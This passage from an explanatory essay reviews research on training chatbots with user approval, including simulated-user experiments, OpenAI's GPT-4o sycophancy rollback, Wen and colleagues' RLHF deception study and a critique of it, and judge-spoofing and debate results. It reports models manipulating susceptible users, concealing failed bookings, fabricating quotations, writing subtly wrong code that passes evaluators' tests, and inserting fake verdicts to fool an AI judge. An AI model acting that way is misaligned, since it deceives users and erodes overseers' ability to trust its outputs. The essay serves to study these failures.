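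In the therapy setting, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful, and eventually the judge was rejecting almost 100% of the therapy conversations. For example, the judge might let through both "please don't gamble tonight" and "I understand why you want to gamble tonight", and a susceptible user might rate the second higher. Training then makes the chatbot more sympathetic to gambling, and its replies in the next round go a little further. Each filtered dataset could look mild while its ratings still trained the chatbot towards more harmful replies.

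Williams and colleagues also tried counting some of the rejected conversations as negative, as Cursor did with broken tool calls, but this didn't solve the problem. A program can recognise every invalid call, but a judge sometimes misses manipulation.

In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed calls, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. It rejected false confirmations, so the chatbot stopped making them and began talking users out of booking instead. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot answers that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first.

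This may be worse for the user than a false confirmation, which they will eventually discover. A user who decides against the festival may never learn that the chatbot tried to book and couldn't. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because the incentive remains after the developer removes one form of manipulation, and a subtler form takes its place.

### What standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues also used public tests to check the trained chatbots for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores got slightly worse after training on political questions and after training on therapy conversations in which every user was susceptible. They stayed about the same for the chatbot that singled out a susceptible minority of users and for the one that lied about bookings. After training on risky choices, sycophancy fell, but the chatbot's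 advice became more harmful.

The safety data made the tests more misleading because it greatly improved the therapy chatbot's sycophancy score but did little to stop the harmful advice. A developer who relied on the score would have thought the problem was solved.

This happened partly because the test questions contain no notes about a susceptible user, so nothing in them triggers the behaviour. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guesses that adding such notes would make the scores much worse. A developer could try this with the notes a product stores about its real users. This would probably expose some of the behaviour, but the same researcher expects it to miss some, because the filtering judge also had the relevant context and still overlooked some of the manipulation.

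Williams and colleagues asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning in a scratchpad that users couldn't see, although it had not used one in training. After training on approval, it usually described harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In one booking conversation, it planned to leave out the failed search because "Mentioning the error is not helpful". It disclosed the omission in the scratchpad but presented it as good service. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also used an unusually forceful prompt for the scratchpad, because otherwise the reasoning was vague.

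### Would real users teach a model the same things?

Simulated users made these behaviours easier to learn. The model playing a susceptible overspender had instructions that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", so the chatbot only had to discover a preference the researchers had written down. The chatbot also learned from ratings of every conversation, while real users rate very few replies. In the main experiments, approval was the only reward, whereas products usually combine it with others.

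Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't represent real users in every setting. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn manipulation, and that some real users surely give such feedback. People like to have their views confirmed, and they rate a reply before its consequences appear. They often can't see what the chatbot has done, and a few want to teach it bad behaviour. The researchers say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions and did not try to estimate how often it does.

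This is a good answer to the objection that few people are so easily pleased, but a weaker one to the objection about clues, because the rarer these users are, the more revealing the clues must be. A long chat history might supply such clues, and the notes were partly a stand-in for one. But these experiments did not measure how well a chatbot could recognise a susceptible person from real conversations.

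Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, with conversations about drugs and violence, ethically difficult. They cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on the approval of paid human judges can teach models to mislead those judges. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than paid judges, because a chatbot usually has no information about the judge but may have a lot about the user. The results with judges make concealment from real users more plausible, but they can't confirm that models target particular users.

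They also mention that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. They suggest such training could have contributed to Chai's case. Published conversations can't show whether it did, since a chatbot may say harmful things even if its training never rewarded them.

The hearts experiment at Meta AI involved real users, and its results were much milder. Han and colleagues saw repetitive goodbyes only in the version with the highest weight on predicted hearts, and found that trying several weights effectively limited the problem. Their training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, so the comparison suggests that other rewards can limit how far a model pursues approval. The experiment doesn't rule out rarer harms to particular users, because counting goodbyes wouldn't detect them.

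Researchers can measure manipulation of real people without training a model on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers recorded manipulative cues in the model's messages and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, and some of the participants' decisions had real stakes. Running such a test before and after training a model on user approval would address the main gap left by simulated users.

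### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

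The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change, not just the thumbs data, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. The company still considers the signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI had also seen cases where memory, which lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to another, made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

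A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that are safe separately can go wrong together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, so the candid reply leads by 0.2. A new reward based on thumbs data favours the flattering reply by 0.3, and the developer gives it a weight of 0.4. This adds 0.12 to the flattering reply, so the candid one still wins. Now suppose a second new reward has the same bias and the same weight. Together they add:

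0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24

The flattering reply now scores higher, though neither new reward would have been enough alone. OpenAI doesn't say that its other changes were rewards, and it doesn't publish any weights, so this example illustrates the kind of effect OpenAI describes but doesn't reconstruct the update. OpenAI also doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much difference that reward made.

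In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, OpenAI put more blame on feedback. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, including most of those that examined the model's behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

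Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had doubts about the update. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and a few said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, since users had responded well to it. It later called this the wrong decision.

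The A/B tests were a weak check on this change. OpenAI normally uses them to compare thumbs ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should get good thumbs ratings whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. Chai's measurements of conversation length had the same weakness. Meta's tests did reveal the fault in version 12 of its character chatbots, but only because users engaged less deeply with that version. In an A/B test based on users' reactions, a fault that users like will look like an improvement.

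The GPT-4o update shows that approval from real users can help a worse model through a company's release process. It doesn't reproduce what Williams and colleagues found. OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out susceptible users or that it hid failures in order to win their approval. But even if only 2% of users were susceptible, that would have been 10 million people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

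### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over issues such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence comes from testers' impressions. Under that policy, the testers' doubts about the April update might have been enough to delay it. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

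OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not announce that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The change could discourage replies that please users at first but annoy them later. It would do less to prevent reassurance that users never learn was false, or bad advice that they remain grateful for.

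OpenAI also planned to let users choose a default personality and influence their conversations through real-time feedback. These features could let people ask for blunter answers. But if the company also trained on the resulting approval, the model would have more information about what each user likes to hear. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models needed that information to treat susceptible users differently.

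## Experiments on whether training on human approval hides errors

Users don't stop or edit a response because of errors they don't notice, so a reward based on stops and edits can favour errors that are harder to see. Williams and colleagues saw chatbots hide failed bookings from simulated users. To test whether real people also miss more errors after such training, researchers need tasks with known answers and participants who are trying to judge whether the chatbot's responses are correct.

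*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval hides errors, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and are now old.

### Higher approval without better answers

In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs for hard algorithm problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks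 earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

These evaluators only measured the results. For the questions, the researchers trained the model with one of two reward models. One had learned from earlier evaluators' verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. The rule matched evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

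| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier evaluators' verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. True correctness hardly changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it went from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. After the model was trained on the earlier evaluators' verdicts, the new evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

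The evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students and for more than 70% of the evaluators in each question experiment, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness then improved, and evaluators accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

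### How the errors became harder to catch

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the model defended one answer consistently, used subtler fallacies, and quoted passages selectively or made up more convincing evidence. In one case, it argued that open-access journals would bring publishers more money. It invented quotations with precise figures for the benefits to the British, American and Australian economies, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. Even real figures of this kind would not have supported the argument, because they were about national economies and not publishers' income.

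Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. This made them harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. The trained model wrote less of the code that evaluators check first, such as lines that might read past the end of a list.

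Some of these changes are improvements, since a program that no longer reads past the end of a list has one fewer fault. Wen and colleagues give full test results for four pairs of wrong programs. The trained model's program passed more tests than the original model's in two pairs and fewer in the other two. In one of the pairs where it did worse, it passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. Training sometimes removed the obvious faults and left the subtle ones, and sometimes produced a worse program that looked better.

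The researchers then tried to detect the errors with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier probe had ranked flawed programs above sound ones 99.3% of the time on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On the model trained with the two easiest tests, a similar probe did little better than guessing. This may be because the sleeper agent's activations reflect whether the trigger is present, while a model that has only learned to write code that passes simple tests may have no internal sign that a program is wrong.

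### A model that couldn't read the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with the question task. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

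They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they ran the new set-up with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the order of answer and reasoning may also have contributed to the original result.

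Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper presents the training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text, and that a company would treat missing text as a bug.

The objection matters less for the reward model than for the model being trained. Users often react without seeing the relevant facts, as Kongsilp's simulated customers did, so a reward based on their reactions misses those facts too. But a deployed model can usually read the document it is answering questions about, which gives it a chance to earn approval by answering correctly.

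Chandna and colleagues didn't have people evaluate the corrected model, so they can't tell whether its remaining errors had become more convincing. Suppose evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Out of 100 answers, the number that were wrong but accepted would have been:

before: 51 × 0.467 ≈ 24

after: 28 × 0.702 ≈ 20

People would have believed slightly fewer wrong answers overall, even though each wrong answer was harder to catch. A developer needs to measure both accuracy and the share of errors people miss, because either one alone could be misleading.

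The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain the programming model to check. The reward also came from a rule about two tests, not from a person's approval. With only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues also point out that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability. More skilled programmers, or the same students with an hour per program, might have caught many of the errors.

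Carroll also worked on the simulated-user experiments, and the critics don't dispute the general risk. They write that optimising for user feedback has already led models to mislead people in real products. They question how often training on paid annotators' feedback has this effect when the training works properly.

### A judge that could see everything

A later experiment avoided the problem of missing information, but used an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes that judged it correct.

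Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable. The trained model had begun to add comments to its solutions that were made to look like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The model also used authoritative language and claimed that some problems were flawed. A person would probably recognize a fake verdict, so the experiment is better evidence about automated judges than about users. But developers such as Cursor also use automated judges to interpret users' replies.

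Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model took turns writing solutions and arguing that a solution was wrong, and the judge read the solution and the critique before voting. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77.3% for training on the true answers. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer.

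Without a cap on length, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured long texts. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solution had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge choose the better of two solutions without a critic, but the model learned to exploit this even faster than single verdicts. Developers who turn regenerations into preference pairs therefore can't assume that comparisons are safer than individual ratings.

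### Helping people find errors

An assistant could point out errors that evaluators would otherwise miss, but evaluators may also adopt the assistant's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with help from a fact-checking model. The study focused on claims where the model was unsure. With one form of assistance, the share of wrong verdicts fell from 28.7% to 20.7% on claims the model had judged correctly. On claims it had misjudged, the change from 38.5% to 36.0% was not significant. Other forms of assistance made raters rely on the model too much, which helped on some claims but led to more mistakes on others. These percentages also count true claims that raters rejected, so the number of missed errors may have changed by a different amount.

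*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a less successful form of help, in which participants saw the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Participants did much better when the model was right but no better when it was wrong, when 61% still adopted its suggestion. An assistant like this would do little to reduce the errors that people and the model both miss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies a general difficulty behind such results, which is that judges know the model is usually right but don't know when it is wrong.

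Another approach has people judge criticism of an answer instead of only the answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people solved fewer exam problems correctly than the models did, but did better when they evaluated the models' work. On maths problems, a small model's first answers were right 46.1% of the time. People who critiqued those answers reached 53.1%, and people working with critiques of critiques reached 56.3%. This is encouraging for tasks that people can't do well themselves, but more than 40% of the verdicts were still wrong. These results are also compared with the model's accuracy, so they don't measure how many errors the same people would have missed without the critiques.

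These studies tested ways to help evaluators but did not train a model on the improved verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did train on assisted verdicts, but those verdicts came from an AI judge. It is therefore unknown whether a model would learn to hide errors from a person who has an assistant, as it learned to hide them from people who wrote a few simple tests.

### Models that admit mistakes

A model could also report its own errors. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a way to teach this by fine-tuning on pairs of questions. In one example, a user asks for the term for cells dying from injury, and the model wrongly answers "apoptosis". The user then asks whether it was telling the truth, and the model is trained to say that it was not.

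This could reduce missed errors if users ask, or if the product asks automatically after each task. But the model can only admit errors it can recognise. The training examples use factual questions with known answers, where errors are easier to recognise than a subtle fault in a long program. If the probe failed on the programming model because nothing in the model's activations marked the programs as wrong, asking the model would fail too.

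Training on interventions would discourage a model from admitting mistakes if the admissions led users to send work back, just as it would discourage the warning about untested refunds in the Composer example. To keep the model admitting mistakes, a developer would have to reward the admissions separately, or at least not count the resulting interventions against the model.

### Users who aren't looking for errors

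Unlike the evaluators in Wen's experiment, whose only job was to judge outputs they knew might be wrong, users of a product have work to finish and mostly intervene when something bothers them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed how this affects the errors people catch. They had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a fault that failed the project's checks, and sometimes introduced a silent fault that passed them. Participants readily noticed the faults that failed the checks but often missed the silent ones, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

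In interviews with 12 other people who regularly used AI, one said they didn't look at much of what an agent did "unless it is not working". Another said they became more careful after finding that an AI had cited a nonexistent article. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't train a model on anyone's reactions, but their results suggest that a log of interventions would contain many of the visible failures and few of the silent ones.

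None of these experiments used real users' interventions as the reward, so one can only infer how far the results apply to products. Users probably miss more silent errors than paid evaluators do, even before any training. The students accepted 29.6% of the original model's wrong programs after up to ten minutes of testing each one, and few users would test a program so thoroughly without a reason.

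It is less clear that training on signals from ordinary use would make errors as much harder to see as training on requested judgments. If people object to 70% of wrong programs when asked to judge them, but to only 20% in ordinary use, hiding the faults completely would avoid 70 objections per 100 wrong programs in the first case and 20 in the second. The reward for hiding faults is therefore smaller in ordinary use, but so is the reward for fixing them. Style, speed and tone would have relatively more influence on training.

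Training on interventions would still tend to reduce visible faults. If 100 outputs contain 10 visible faults and 10 silent ones, and training halves only the visible ones, the silent share of the remaining faults rises from 50% to 67%. The product has improved and no individual fault has become harder to see, but a user who runs into trouble less often may also check less. Several interviewees in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues described relaxing their checking in this way, including one who stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

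Users have more time than the evaluators. They run a program for weeks and may discover a fault that nobody could have found in ten minutes. *RLHS* (2025) supports waiting for such discoveries. It trained models on feedback that took simulated later consequences into account. These models got lower ratings for immediate satisfaction than models trained on ordinary feedback, but they were more useful and people rated them higher in hindsight. A product that retrains every five hours, as Cursor's does, will have replaced the model by the time most slow faults appear. The developer could still use later reactions by keeping the old outputs and updating their labels, but the data would no longer be on-policy.

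The developer's usual checks may not reveal the problem either. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who read a few outputs can be misled just as the study's evaluators were. Measuring how well a reward model predicts people's choices may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu separately corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The standard accuracy score had hardly changed when the reward signal had halved, at which point between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. To find silent errors in a sample of untouched outputs, a developer therefore needs a stricter check than the users applied, such as a full set of tests or review by experts without a time limit.
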